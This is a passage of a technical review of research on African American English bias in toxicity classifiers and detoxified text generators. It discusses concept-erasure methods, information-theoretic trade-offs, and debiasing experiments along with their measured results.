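The first term on the right, imputation, is 0.28 bits in the invented corpus, and no edit to the representation can change it. The label-aware adversaries in the previous section try to lower the second term.

For two binary labels, imputation alone can reach an AUROC of

0.5 + |β|/2,

where β is the difference between the groups' rates of toxic labels. In the invented corpus β is 0.6, so the ceiling is 0.80. To see why, draw one AAE text and one other text at random and guess that the toxic one is in AAE. With probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, only the AAE text is toxic and the guess is right. With probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, it is wrong. In the remaining 32% of cases the labels match, and a coin toss is right half the time, which brings the total to 0.80. By the label rates that Halevy and colleagues measured, the ceiling would be about 0.79 for the Founta corpus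 and 0.59 for Davidson's.

The ceiling applies to attacks on the representation only if there is no conditional leakage. An attack that exceeds it therefore proves that the representation leaks information about the attribute beyond what the label reveals. Conditional leakage is still possible when an attack stays below the ceiling, because erasure may have made the attribute harder to predict across labels while leaving it predictable among texts with the same label.

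### An eraser that takes the label into account

He and colleagues propose Task-Conditional LEACE, a version of LEACE that removes c₀ and c₁ but leaves the last term of the covariance alone. A developer needs both labels to fit it, but can then apply the same projection to every new example without either one. For race and toxicity, a linear classifier could still predict dialect from the resulting representation, but only to the extent that toxicity predicts it.

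They tested it on 19,237 chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the sensitive attribute was the presence of a chest tube, which shows the patient has had treatment. About 88% of images with a tube and 11% of those without one showed a collapsed lung, so β is about 0.77 and the imputation ceiling is 0.886.

| AUROC | Original | LEACE | Task-Conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
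| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Chest tube, attacker doesn't know the diagnosis | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Chest tube, within each diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

LEACE lowered the linear classifier's score by 0.176, while the new method lowered it by only 0.042. LEACE would have looked better in an audit that did not account for diagnosis, since the attack reached only 0.804, well under the ceiling. Within each diagnosis, though, the two methods leaked about equally, and neither came close to stopping a neural network from recovering the attribute, because both remove only linear information.

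The second experiment used photographs of celebrities and 85 pairs of attributes, most of them weakly associated. For the most strongly associated third of the pairs, the new method removed about two thirds of the loss that LEACE caused in comparisons between images from different groups. Across all 85 pairs, the improvement was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

All these tests are on images. The algebra holds for any representation with two binary labels, so the conflict carries over to text, but the new method's benefit for race and toxicity is only an inference. The method would also need enough examples of every combination. He and colleagues had only about 100 X-rays with a tube but no collapsed lung to fit each projection, and they suspect that this made the method less effective for that group. The Davidson corpus has a similarly small number of AAE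 tweets labelled harmless.

### Preserving the task's covariance

*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) introduces SPLINCE. Like LEACE, it reduces the covariance of the representations with the sensitive attribute to zero, but it also keeps their covariance with the task label unchanged. This is possible unless the two covariances point in the same direction.

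One test resembling the problem of race and toxicity used toxic and non-toxic comments in English, German and French, and varied how often the toxic ones were in English. The researchers removed language from the representations, retrained the last layer of the toxicity classifier, and tested it on comments where toxicity and language were unrelated. As the correlation in the training data grew, SPLINCE increasingly outperformed LEACE, both in overall accuracy and in accuracy on the worst-performing combination of language and label. Languages differ much more than dialects of English do, so the size of the benefit may not transfer to dialects.

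The advantage also depends on whether the classifier is retrained after the erasure. Holstege and colleagues prove that SPLINCE and LEACE lead to identical predictions if a developer retrains a linear classifier without regularisation (a penalty on large weights), because both methods delete the same subspace and retraining can compensate for any other difference. On the X-rays, He and colleagues found almost no difference between the two methods for retrained linear classifiers. SPLINCE also does not avoid the conflict they describe. Because it hides the attribute overall and keeps the task signal, some information about the attribute must remain among examples with the same label.

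The choice matters more for language models, because retraining their last layer usually takes too much compute. Holstege and colleagues tested whether Llama models would continue a sentence about a profession with "he" or "she". They wanted to remove stereotypes, such as that plumbers are men, and keep facts, such as that a waitress is a woman. In Llama 2 7B, a one-point increase in a profession's stereotype score originally multiplied the odds of "he" by 3.59. Both LEACE and SPLINCE reduced this factor to below 1. The factor for the factual score fell from 15.71 to 12.14 with LEACE and rose to 24.27 with SPLINCE. In Llama 3 8B, it fell from 19.02 to 7.68 with LEACE and to 13.43 with SPLINCE. Preserving a covariance exactly therefore does not keep the model's behaviour unchanged, though SPLINCE retained more factual information than LEACE in all three models tested.

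### Nonlinear erasure of race from tweets

Hiding an attribute from neural networks requires making it fully independent of the representation. When race and the task are unrelated, this can be done with little loss of task accuracy. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) used tweets balanced by sentiment and dialect, which they call race. A neural network could initially predict dialect from the representations with 88.0% accuracy. Two earlier methods, FaRM and KRaM, lowered this to 53.7% (chance is 50%), while sentiment accuracy fell only from 75.8% to 73.9%. With their own method, LEOPARD, dialect was somewhat easier to predict and sentiment accuracy was somewhat lower.

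These figures may overstate how well the older methods work. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2025), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, ran several kinds of attack on representations of tweets and reported the result of the most successful one. The best earlier method left race predictable at 9 to 13 percentage points above chance. Their own method, Obliviator, reduced prediction to chance. It trains a sequence of small networks to reduce a measure of dependence that is zero only if no smooth function of the representation correlates with race. Between rounds, it rearranges the representation to make the remaining useful information easier to preserve.

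Akbari and colleagues then varied the correlation between dialect and sentiment. In one version, 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones were in AAE, the same proportions as in the invented corpus. The more skewed the data, the more sentiment accuracy Obliviator lost for a given reduction in information about race. They attribute this to the biased estimate of the true dependence that a skewed sample gives.

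That may be part of the explanation, but if the correlation is real, some loss would remain even with a perfect estimate. He and colleagues also prove a nonlinear version of their result. If a representation is fully independent of race but still informative about a task correlated with race, it must reveal something about race once the task label is known. The size of the loss also depends on the model. Akbari and colleagues show that, on a set of biographies, Obliviator removed gender from DeepSeek's representations with much less damage to the prediction of professions than from BERT's. A better representation can reduce the loss, but not the part that follows from the correlation.

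For several attributes, Saillenfest and Lemberger suggest adding up one erasure loss per attribute. This resembles UDDIA's sum and misses the same cases, since both losses would be zero in the earlier two-coin example.

### How much information can survive

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives an upper limit on what any method can keep. Let h′ be the representation after erasure. It depends on race only through the original representation h, so

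I(h′;h) = I(h′;h,a) = I(h′;a) + I(h′;h|a).

Perfect erasure makes I(h′;a) zero, and the last term cannot exceed H(h|a), the uncertainty about the original representation that remains once race is known. Therefore

I(h′;h) ≤ H(h|a).

The paper assumes a finite set of representations, none of which occurs in more than one group. If there are 1,024 equally common representations, 512 from each of two groups, the original representations contain 10 bits of information, and perfect erasure can keep up to 9.

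If one bit in ten is lost, it could be the one needed to detect toxicity. When the groups' distributions have the same shape, the paper's method reaches the limit by pairing each representation from one group with one from the other and mapping both to the same output. Many pairings reach the limit equally well. One of them might match toxic AAE texts with harmless texts in other dialects, which would keep the maximum amount of information overall but make the output useless for detecting toxicity.

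The same reasoning gives a limit for the toxicity label itself:

I(h′;b) ≤ I(h′;a,b) = I(h′;b|a) ≤ H(b|a).

In the invented corpus, H(b|a) is 0.72 bits. A representation with no information about dialect can therefore keep at most 0.72 of the 1 bit needed to determine the toxicity label, and loses at least the 0.28 bits that the two attributes share. This limit holds without the paper's assumptions about the representations.

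*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* also reports a test on text. The researchers removed information about religion from OpenAI embeddings of online comments, then trained a model to predict toxicity scores. Their method made the predicted scores depend less on religion than the competing methods did, with only a small increase in prediction error. They did not vary the correlation between religion and toxicity.

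### The cost in classification errors

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, express the cost as an error rate. If a classifier satisfies demographic parity, the error rates of two groups must add up to at least the difference between their base rates, which here are the shares of texts labelled toxic:

error for AAE + error for others ≥ |β|.

In the invented corpus, annotators labelled 80% of the AAE texts and 20% of the other texts toxic. Suppose the classifier flags the same share p of the texts in each dialect. It must then disagree with at least |0.8 − p| of the labels on the AAE texts and at least |p − 0.2| of the labels on the others. These two error rates add up to at least 0.6 for any p, so at least one of them is 30% or more. This holds for every classifier that flags the same share of both dialects, however good its representations are.

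Overall accuracy can hide these errors, because the bound does not depend on the size of the groups. In the Founta corpus, annotators labelled 84% of AAE tweets toxic and 26% of the others. A classifier could match every label on the other tweets, flag 26% of AAE tweets as toxic, and disagree with 58% of the AAE labels. Its overall error rate would be only about 0.8%, because so few of the tweets are in AAE.

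Approximate parity lowers the minimum sum of the two groups' error rates by the remaining gap between their flag rates. Zhao and Gordon tested this on US census records, predicting whether people earned at least $50,000 and using an adversary to hide their sex. In the data, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women earned that much. At a moderate setting, the adversary cut the gap in predictions from 18.9 to 3.2 percentage points, while the sum of the two error rates rose from 27.5% to 29.5%. The strongest setting narrowed the gap only slightly more, to 2.8 points, but raised the sum to 36.0%.

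### How the cause of the correlation determines the constraint

He and colleagues' proof means that when dialect and toxicity are correlated, a useful linear score cannot satisfy both demographic parity and equalised odds, so a developer has to choose between them. In 2021, Victor Veitch and colleagues proposed basing the choice on a causal model of the data. According to Saillenfest and Lemberger's summary, the approach assumes that part of the input is independent of the protected attribute, and it penalises differences between whichever output distributions should match under the causal model.

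The invented corpus could have arisen in at least two ways. In the first, the annotators labeled every text correctly, but a keyword search missed most of the harmless AAE. Forty of the 50 AAE texts and 10 of the 50 others are hostile, and a classifier that responded only to hostility would flag exactly those texts. Its decisions would be independent of dialect given the label, but not overall. Forcing it to flag both groups at the same rate would introduce mistakes. The right goal would be independence given the label, which is what a task-conditional eraser aims for.

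In the second, only 10 texts in each dialect are hostile, but the annotators also marked 30 harmless AAE texts as toxic because they misread the dialect. The same ideal classifier would flag 10 texts in each group, which satisfies parity. But it would violate equalised odds, because it would flag only a quarter of the AAE texts labelled toxic and all of those in other dialects. A method that enforced independence within each label would therefore penalise the classifier for correctly leaving the 30 misread texts unflagged. Measured against the labels, its error rates would be 60% for AAE, entirely because of the annotators' mistakes, and zero for the others. These rates add up to exactly the minimum that Zhao and Gordon's bound allows.

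Both histories produce the same table of dialects and labels, so a developer cannot determine from the table which constraint to use. The developer would need new evidence, such as a random sample of AAE tweets or labels from people who know the dialect. A real corpus may also combine the two problems. If 25 of the AAE texts were hostile and annotators had mislabelled another 15, a perfectly accurate classifier would satisfy neither constraint.

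## Experiments on debiasing toxicity classifiers

Several research teams have tried to remove the link between dialect and toxicity in classifiers trained on the Davidson and Founta tweets. They judge success mainly by the false positive rate on AAE, the share of harmless AAE tweets that a classifier flags as toxic. This rate is uncertain because it relies on annotators' labels to determine which tweets are harmless and on the Blodgett model's estimates to determine which are in AAE, and both can be wrong.

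### Adversarial training against a dialect predictor

Xia and colleagues trained three networks: an encoder, a toxicity classifier and an adversary that predicts from the encoder's output whether a tweet is in AAE. The encoder and classifier first learn to detect toxicity without the adversary. Then the adversary learns to recognise AAE, while the encoder learns to push the adversary's output towards 50% and still keep the information the classifier uses.

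The adversary is not given the toxicity label, so the method treats the whole correlation between dialect and toxicity as an error, including any part that comes from real abuse.

| Training corpus | AAE tweets used for testing | False positives before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founta | Harmless tweets from the same corpus | 20.9% | 17.7% |
| Founta | 20,000 tweets from Blodgett's collection | 16.4% | 14.3% |
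| Davidson | Harmless tweets from the same corpus | 38.3% | 42.6% |
| Davidson | 20,000 tweets from Blodgett's collection | 23.7% | 24.3% |

These figures are for the "offensive" or "abusive" label. Accuracy fell from 81.2% to 80.3% on Founta's corpus and from 91.9% to 90.7% on Davidson's. Xia and colleagues give no false positive rates for other dialects, so it is unclear whether the gap between dialects narrowed.

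They attribute the failure on the Davidson corpus to its test set, which had only 49 harmless AAE tweets, so a rise of 4.3 points is about two tweets. But the rate also rose slightly on the 20,000 tweets from Blodgett's collection, which a small test set cannot explain. The training data probably also had too few harmless AAE tweets.

The adversary could still recognise AAE throughout training, and its accuracy fell by at most ten points. When training continued beyond six to eight passes through the data, the toxicity classifier's accuracy also dropped sharply. The correlation doesn't make such a large loss unavoidable, because dialect and toxicity share only about 0.015 bits of information in the Founta corpus, so hiding dialect should reduce overall accuracy there only slightly. The training may have removed information about toxicity unnecessarily, as null-space projection did in the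 experiments by Kumar and colleagues.

### Filtering, ensembles and relabelling

Zhou and colleagues compared three approaches on 86,000 tweets from the Founta corpus, using RoBERTa-large, a pretrained language model, as the classifier.

The first method trains an ensemble of two models. A weak model receives only a tweet's estimated dialect, and a full model receives the text. Training combines their predictions, so the full model gains little by learning what dialect already predicts. The researchers then discard the weak model. The method assumes that anything dialect alone can predict about toxicity is spurious.

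Filtering the training data requires no information about dialect, but it assumes that shortcuts such as dialect make a tweet easy to classify. AFLite repeatedly discards tweets that simple linear classifiers label correctly. DataMaps tracks a classifier's confidence in each tweet's label during training and sorts the tweets into easy, ambiguous and hard groups. Each filtered dataset contained a third of the original data, with the same share of toxic tweets.

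Another debiasing method is to relabel the data. The researchers gave GPT-3 four example pairs and had it rewrite tweets in African American English (AAE) as white-aligned English. If a toxicity classifier judged the new version of a tweet labelled toxic to be harmless, they relabelled the original as harmless. They changed 954 of 8,260 labels. The method assumes that a tweet and its translation deserve the same label.

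The table gives the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged tweets that are toxic with the share of toxic tweets that the classifier flags. The last two columns come from 12,000 other tweets by users who had reported their race.

| Method | F1 | False positives, AAE | Flagged, African American authors | Flagged, white authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 92.3 | 16.8% | 12.6% | 7.2% |
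| Ensemble | 92.3 | 16.1% | 12.6% | 7.5% |
| AFLite | 91.9 | 16.8% | 11.6% | 7.3% |
| DataMaps, hard tweets | 92.6 | 13.7% | 11.7% | 6.4% |
| DataMaps, easy tweets | 91.9 | 19.5% | 16.3% | 8.5% |
| Relabelling | 91.6 | 12.7% | 10.6% | 6.9% |

Relabelling did best on both dialect and race. It beat training on hard tweets by only one point for AAE, but it left a gap of 3.7 points between Black and white authors, compared with 5.3. This difference rests on few tweets. If African American authors contributed in proportion to their numbers, they wrote about 1,100 of the 12,000 tweets, and relabelling kept about 22 of those from being flagged.

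A weaker correlation between AAE and toxicity in the training data did not mean a fairer classifier. The correlation was 0.35 after relabelling and 0.29 among the hard tweets, yet the relabelled data produced the fairer classifier. A likely reason is that filtering discards tweets whether or not their labels are right, while relabelling targets the labels most likely to be wrong.

GPT-3's translations also removed swear words. "Retweet if you fuck with this!!!!" became "Retweet if you like this!", so some labels may have changed because the profanity was gone and not because the dialect was different. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changed labels and on average agreed with 84%. If that rate holds for all 954 changes, about 150 were mistakes. Zhou and colleagues present the method as a proof of concept and warn against using it in practice. They recommend having people who speak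 AAE label the tweets.

On the Davidson corpus, the ensemble lowered false positives on AAE from 24.8% to 22.9%. Filtering did not work there, because 99.7% of the easy tweets were toxic and the researchers could not keep the share of toxic tweets constant.

### Selecting words that work the same way in every dialect

Chuang, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Biases in Toxic Language Detection through Invariant Rationalization*, also used three networks. A generator selects a few words from each tweet. One predictor estimates toxicity from those words alone, and another also receives the tweet's estimated dialect. Training penalises the generator whenever knowing the dialect leads to better predictions. If z is the selection, a the dialect and b the toxicity label, the goal is

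H(b|z) = H(b|z,a), or equivalently I(a;b|z) = 0.

This is the conditional term that UDDIA leaves out, with the selected words replacing the text. The method assumes that real signs of toxicity mean the same thing in every dialect. If annotators treat "ass" differently in AAE, the word doesn't fit this assumption, so the generator should learn to avoid it or to select other words that make its meaning clear.

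However, the condition still allows some dialect markers. In the invented "finna" corpus, selecting no words leaves the dialect-aware predictor with a 0.28-bit advantage. Selecting "finna" or "gonna" removes the advantage, because either word identifies the dialect. The training objective would therefore favour selecting a harmless word that reveals only dialect.

On the same Founta tweets that Zhou and colleagues used, the method lowered the false positive rate on AAE from 16.9% to 14.0%, while F1 fell from 91.7 to 91.0. Relabelling and training on hard tweets achieved lower false positive rates, though with a larger version of RoBERTa.

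Chuang and colleagues also trained a version that used categories of words, such as identity terms and swear words, instead of dialect. This version lowered false positives on tweets that mention minority identities from 8.4% to 3.4%, but raised them on AAE tweets from 16.9% to 19.6%. The dialect version lowered both, to 3.4% and 14.0%. Each result is an average of only three runs, but the rise on AAE tweets is more than twice the standard deviation. Correcting for one kind of bias can therefore make another worse, even when correcting for the second reduces both.

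### A specialist classifier for AAE

Halevy and colleagues use dialect instead of trying to hide it from the classifier. In their ensemble, a general BERT-based classifier checks every tweet first. If it flags a tweet as toxic and the Blodgett model identifies that tweet as AAE, a specialist classifier makes the final decision. The specialist is another BERT model, trained first on unlabelled AAE tweets and then on the AAE tweets in the toxicity corpora. The method assumes that the same words should be interpreted differently in different dialects. *Disentangling Dialect from Social Bias via Multitask Learning to Improve Fairness* (2024) applies a similar idea in a single network, trained to recognise AAE and social bias together.

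The specialist receives only tweets that the general classifier has flagged, so it can clear a tweet but not flag a new one. This design by itself reduces false positives somewhat. In the table, the first figure in each cell is for BERT alone and the second is for the ensemble.

| Labels | Accuracy | False positives, AAE | False positives, other tweets | Toxic or hateful AAE tweets missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
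| Davidson, toxic | 96.5% → 96.4% | 30.8% → 26.2% | 10.8% → 12.1% | 0.2% → 0.4% |
| Four corpora combined, toxic | 91.5% → 91.4% | 30.0% → 27.7% | 4.6% → 5.2% | 0.8% → 1.6% |
| Three corpora combined, hate | 94.3% → 94.2% | 3.5% → 0.8% | 2.4% → 2.1% | 52.4% → 79.5% |

On the Founta corpus alone, the false positive rate on tweets in African American English (AAE) fell from 22.9% to 18.3% with no change in accuracy. But the Founta test set had only 17 harmless AAE tweets and the Davidson test set had 13, so the improvement on each corpus is less than one tweet per run. On the four combined corpora, BERT flagged AAE tweets 2.85 times as often as other tweets, and the ensemble still flagged them 2.78 times as often.

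Halevy and colleagues also tested MinDiff, a method that penalises a classifier when its predicted probabilities differ between dialects. The classifier trained with MinDiff was only 63% accurate on the combined toxicity labels. Its error rates had standard deviations of almost 50 points, which suggests that it flagged nearly everything in some runs and almost nothing in others.

### False positives and missed abuse

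A classifier that never flagged AAE would have no false positives on the dialect but would miss all abuse written in it, much of which may target other Black people. Low or equal false positive rates can hide this failure because they are calculated only from tweets labelled non-toxic.

By the test set's labels, the ensemble wrongly flagged about 15 fewer harmless AAE tweets as hate speech than BERT did, but missed about 13 more of the roughly 49 hateful ones. Errors in identifying dialect can also expose Black people to abuse from outsiders. In one run, the general classifier correctly flagged two tweets abusing Black people, but the dialect model mistook them for AAE and the specialist cleared them. Chuang and colleagues' classifier similarly cleared a tweet about beating an ex-partner that the uncorrected classifier had flagged.

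Halevy and colleagues argue that some of the toxic tweets their ensemble seemed to miss were not toxic. In one run, the ensemble did not flag ten African American English (AAE) tweets that annotators had labelled toxic. Halevy and colleagues reread all ten and judged five harmless, two unclear and three toxic. The sample is very small, and the people judging the tweets had designed the method, but the result is consistent with annotators misreading AAE.

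Xia and colleagues give another reason to rely on false positives. If annotators label too much AAE as toxic, the tweets they still label harmless are probably the most clearly harmless, so a classifier that flags one as toxic is almost certainly wrong. The rate of missed abuse depends on the toxic labels, which are in doubt.

This is a good argument for giving false positives more weight when the labels cover general toxicity. It is weaker for the combined hate labels, which annotators gave to 8% of AAE tweets and 7% of the others. These similar rates show much less sign of overlabelling, so the rise in missed hate from 52% to 80% is harder to dismiss. A fair test would report false positives and false negatives for each dialect, using labels from people who know AAE.

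Some corrections try to avoid the trade-off by removing less information. In *Hierarchical Adversarial Correction to Mitigate Identity Term Bias in Toxicity Detection*, Schäfer, Heid and Klinger (2024) worry that a classifier which associates toxicity with frequently abused groups will miss abuse of other groups. In their data, 61% of toxic comments mention an identity, compared with 40% of non-toxic comments. Their encoder learns to recognise that a comment mentions some group, while adversaries discourage it from representing which one. With this correction, the F1 score for toxicity stayed at 0.64, whereas masking the words most associated with each group lowered it to 0.55. They also found that adversarial correction helped the classifier generalise to groups absent from its training data.

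### Correcting for race, gender and religion

*Toward Understanding Bias Correlations for Mitigation in NLP* (Cheng, Ge and Liu, 2022) compared correcting biases separately with correcting them jointly. It used about 404,000 online comments labelled for toxicity and for the groups they mention, so "race" here means the racial group mentioned. Annotators labelled 31% of comments mentioning Black people toxic, and 28% of those mentioning white people, compared with 11% of all comments.

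The method limits how far each group's rates of false positives and missed toxicity can differ from the overall rates. The bias score is the sum of these differences, so a lower score is better.

| Corrected for | Accuracy | Gender bias | Racial bias | Religious bias | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.1% | 10.4 | 66.0 | 41.2 | 117.5 |
| Gender | 89.8% | 5.5 | 47.8 | 26.5 | 79.9 |
| Race | 89.5% | 7.8 | 39.6 | 35.0 | 82.3 |
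| Religion | 89.4% | 11.3 | 66.5 | 26.4 | 104.2 |

Correcting for gender also reduced racial bias by more than a quarter, and reduced religious bias almost as much as correcting for religion did. This partly supports treating attributes separately, since a developer who corrects for one may also reduce bias on others. But correcting for religion left gender and racial bias slightly worse.

Cheng and colleagues connect the shared benefit to a finding in social psychology that people who are prejudiced against one group tend to be prejudiced against others. Another, simpler explanation is that the corrected classifiers may have flagged fewer comments overall, which could by itself shrink the differences in false positives for many groups. They ranked comments by toxicity about as well as the original but were more accurate, which suggests that they did flag fewer. Flagging fewer comments can't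 be the whole explanation, because the religion-corrected classifier was also more accurate but had no less racial bias.

Correcting for all three attributes together gave a total bias of 30.7, with 90.0% accuracy. The 30.7 is not directly comparable with the 79.9 for gender alone, because the researchers used a different measure for classifiers corrected for several attributes. It compares each group with the average for its own category, such as race, instead of with all comments. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 30% of harmless comments mentioning Black people, 28% of those mentioning white people and 8% of all harmless comments. The original measure adds the two groups' differences from 8%, which are 22 and 20 points, to get 42. The new one adds their differences from the 29% average for race, which are 1 point each, to get 2.

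The classifier corrected for three attributes is most fairly compared with those corrected for two, which scored between 32.8 and 37.4 on the new measure. Adding the third attribute therefore improved the score by about 2 to 7 points. The scores for individual attributes follow no clear pattern. For example, a classifier corrected for gender and religion had less racial bias (6.0) than one corrected for gender and race (8.3).

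Like UDDIA's loss, the joint correction adds up separate terms for gender, race and religion, with no term for combinations of attributes. The experiment therefore compares correcting for the attributes together with correcting for them one at a time, and doesn't test the term that the independence assumption leaves out. When comments mentioned Black men or white men, the jointly corrected classifier wrongly flagged them more often, and missed less of their toxicity, than when comments mentioned only one of those identities.

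Joint correction did not reduce final accuracy, although F1 and bias tended to rise together during training. Cheng and colleagues found stronger evidence of interference between corrections in word embeddings, the vectors that represent words in a model. They deleted the directions associated with each attribute and measured the average distance between words for groups and words for stereotypes, where a higher score means less bias. Correcting for race alone raised the racial score from 0.892 to 0.925, but correcting for gender first and then race left it at 0.892. Correcting for race and gender at once gave 0.924. Adding religion lowered the score to 0.880, but this result was not statistically significant.

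### Classifiers built from large language models

Törnberg's comparison showed that large language models share the bias against African American English (AAE). The bias also persists in older classifiers that are still widely used, such as toxic-bert. In Ghimire's test, toxic-bert gave AAE tweets "identity hate" scores 8.8 times as high as those it gave other tweets.

A language model is the cheapest way to replace doubtful labels, but its labels can also be biased. Okpala and Cheng (2025), in *Large Language Model Annotation Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, had models including GPT-4 and Llama-3 label seven hate speech datasets, then trained classifiers on those labels. The classifiers had higher false positive rates on tweets in African American English (AAE) than on tweets in Standard American English. When the prompt mentioned the dialect, the models assigned AAE tweets to negative classes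 even more often. Mentioning the dialect had the opposite effect on the human annotators in the experiment by Sap and colleagues, though they had also received an explanation of some AAE expressions.

Malik, Ng and colleagues (2024), in *Who Speaks Matters*, tested how stable language models' hate speech classifications are. They had Llama-3-8B rewrite 3,000 sentences in each of five dialects, and counted how often a model's classification of a sentence as hateful or not changed. GPT-4-turbo's classification changed for 8.5% of the sentences when they were rewritten in African American English, but for only 2.3% when the original sentence came with a statement that an African American person had said it.

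However, GPT-4-turbo also changed 10.5% of its verdicts for the British versions, so many of the changes may reflect a general sensitivity to rewriting. The rewriting also sometimes altered the content. For example, one AAE version added a remark about having no time for "mess".

The models changed harmless verdicts to hateful more often in AAE or Jamaican English than in the other dialects, though the two larger models, GPT-4-turbo and Llama-3-70B, mostly kept their harmless verdicts. Most of the models also changed some hateful verdicts to harmless, so a lower false positive rate would again not be enough to show that a classifier protects people from abuse. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) reports similar errors in emotion detection. The best models wrongly detected anger more often in AAE than in other English, and GPT-4o-mini missed joy in AAE at least 3.5 times as often.

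Apart from some of Törnberg's, the models in these tests date from 2024 or earlier. The studies mainly measure bias rather than repeat the older comparisons of debiasing methods, but they support the earlier finding that the labels are a large part of the problem. It is still unclear whether relabelling works better than filtering for classifiers built from current language models, and the answer probably depends on who or what supplies the new labels.

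## Experiments on detoxified and debiased text generators

Developers use toxicity labels and classifiers to make text generators less toxic, so mistakes in the labels can carry over to the text a generator writes. Most of the experiments on this used versions of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, and a handful of methods:

- Domain-adaptive pretraining (DAPT) trains the model further on text labelled non-toxic.
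- PPLM trains a toxicity classifier on the model's internal representations. During generation, it adjusts those representations to lower the classifier's estimate of toxicity.
- GeDi combines the model's probabilities for the next token with those of a smaller model trained on non-toxic text.
- DExperts adds two models, an "expert" trained on non-toxic comments and an "anti-expert" trained on toxic ones. It favours tokens that the expert finds more likely than the anti-expert does.
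- Filtering removes toxic documents before training, or generates several continuations and keeps the least toxic.

### Perplexity on AAE and on mentions of minorities

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, applied four of these methods to GPT-2 medium, using online comments labelled for toxicity. They then measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. A perplexity of 60 means that predicting the next token is, on average, as hard as picking from 60 equally likely ones.

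The experiments tested the models on tweets in African American English (AAE) paired with versions in white-aligned English, and on 1,000 other tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Scores from the Perspective API determined which tweets counted as toxic. Filtering finished outputs doesn't change a model's perplexity, so the table omits this method.

| Tweets | GPT-2 | DAPT | PPLM | GeDi |
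|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, white-aligned English | 70 | 222 | 160 | 202 |
| Non-toxic, white-aligned English | 62 | 156 | 133 | 95 |
| Non-toxic, AAE | 193 | 540 | 425 | 328 |
| Non-toxic, mentioning minorities | 129 | 425 | 555 | 384 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that detoxification disproportionately harms both AAE and mentions of minorities. The evidence for mentions is strong. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 4.3 on tweets that mention minorities, compared with 2.1 on harmless white-aligned tweets. For AAE, the absolute difference is large, but GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times as high on AAE as on white-aligned English before detoxification. DAPT multiplied perplexity by 2.8 for AAE and 2.5 for white-aligned English, and the factors for PPLM were nearly equal.

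The harm to AAE is clearer when detoxification is stronger. As Xu and colleagues increased the weight of GeDi's second model, the ratio of AAE perplexity to white-aligned perplexity rose from 3.1 to almost 400. They used a weight of 0.3 for the figures in the table because GeDi's default of 30 made perplexity nearly infinite.

Crowdworkers also compared continuations from the detoxified models with continuations from the original GPT-2. The prompts were the first halves of 50 tweets in each dialect, and three people judged each comparison. All the methods reduced toxicity, but the continuations of AAE prompts were consistently worse in topic, fluency and style than those of white-aligned prompts. Crowdworkers preferred GeDi's continuations for staying on topic half as often when the prompt was in AAE as when it was white-aligned. Fifty prompts per dialect is a small sample, but the result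 supports the perplexity tests with a measure closer to what users would notice.

Xu and colleagues attribute the harm to spurious correlations in toxicity datasets, where abusive comments often mention minorities and annotators misread AAE as toxic. A model trained to avoid the toxic examples also learns to avoid AAE and mentions of minorities. They argue that the labels must be the cause, rather than any particular technique, because all the methods had the same problem.

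However, the methods all used labelled examples from news-site comments, while the test texts were tweets. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this mismatch probably explains some of the increase in perplexity. The mismatch could affect AAE more if the comments contain little of it. A model trained on the same comments without selecting for toxicity would help to separate the effect of the mismatch from the effect of that selection.

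### Filtering the training data

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) reached similar conclusions with a larger model of 1.4 billion parameters. They trained it from scratch on C4, a large collection of web pages, after removing documents with high Perspective scores. The strictest filter kept only the 22% of documents that scored at most 0.05.

The main measure, which later studies also use, is toxicity probability, the share of prompts for which Perspective scores at least one of the model's 25 continuations above 0.5. For toxic prompts, strict filtering lowered this share from 87% to 41%, and adding a filter on the output lowered it to 8%.

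Human raters agreed that the methods reduced toxicity, but after strong detoxification they judged most continuations that still scored above 0.75 for toxicity to be harmless. Of the strictly filtered model's continuations that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay", so lowering the score further could remove mentions of gay people instead of abuse.

Welbl and colleagues measured the effect on each group by loss. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so equal increases in loss mean equal proportional increases in perplexity. Filtering raised the loss more for AAE tweets than for white-aligned ones. This larger increase is better evidence of disproportionate harm to AAE than the absolute perplexities in the study by Xu and colleagues. AAE makes up only about 0.07% of the documents in C4, and the unfiltered model already predicted it less well.

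Filtering also created differences that the original model didn't have. Before filtering, the loss was almost the same for Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors (3.414 and 3.412), but afterwards it was higher for women. Among the ethnic groups, sentences about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss before filtering and the largest increase after it.

Small differences in loss do not prove that a model treats groups equally. Welbl and colleagues show that if an output filter accepts at least a share ε of the model's texts, it cannot raise the loss per token by more than

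−(1/n) ln ε,

where n is the length of the text in tokens. With texts of 100 tokens and a filter that accepts only 1% of them, the limit is about 0.05. A filter could block every text that mentions a female actor and barely affect this measure.

### Toxicity after AAE prompts

Welbl and colleagues also used tweets in each dialect as prompts. Strict filtering reduced toxicity probability from 72% to 22% for AAE prompts and from 59% to 14% for white-aligned ones. The gap narrowed from 13 percentage points to 8, but the ratio between the rates rose from 1.2 to 1.6. Whether filtering made the model fairer by this test depends on whether the gap or the ratio matters more.

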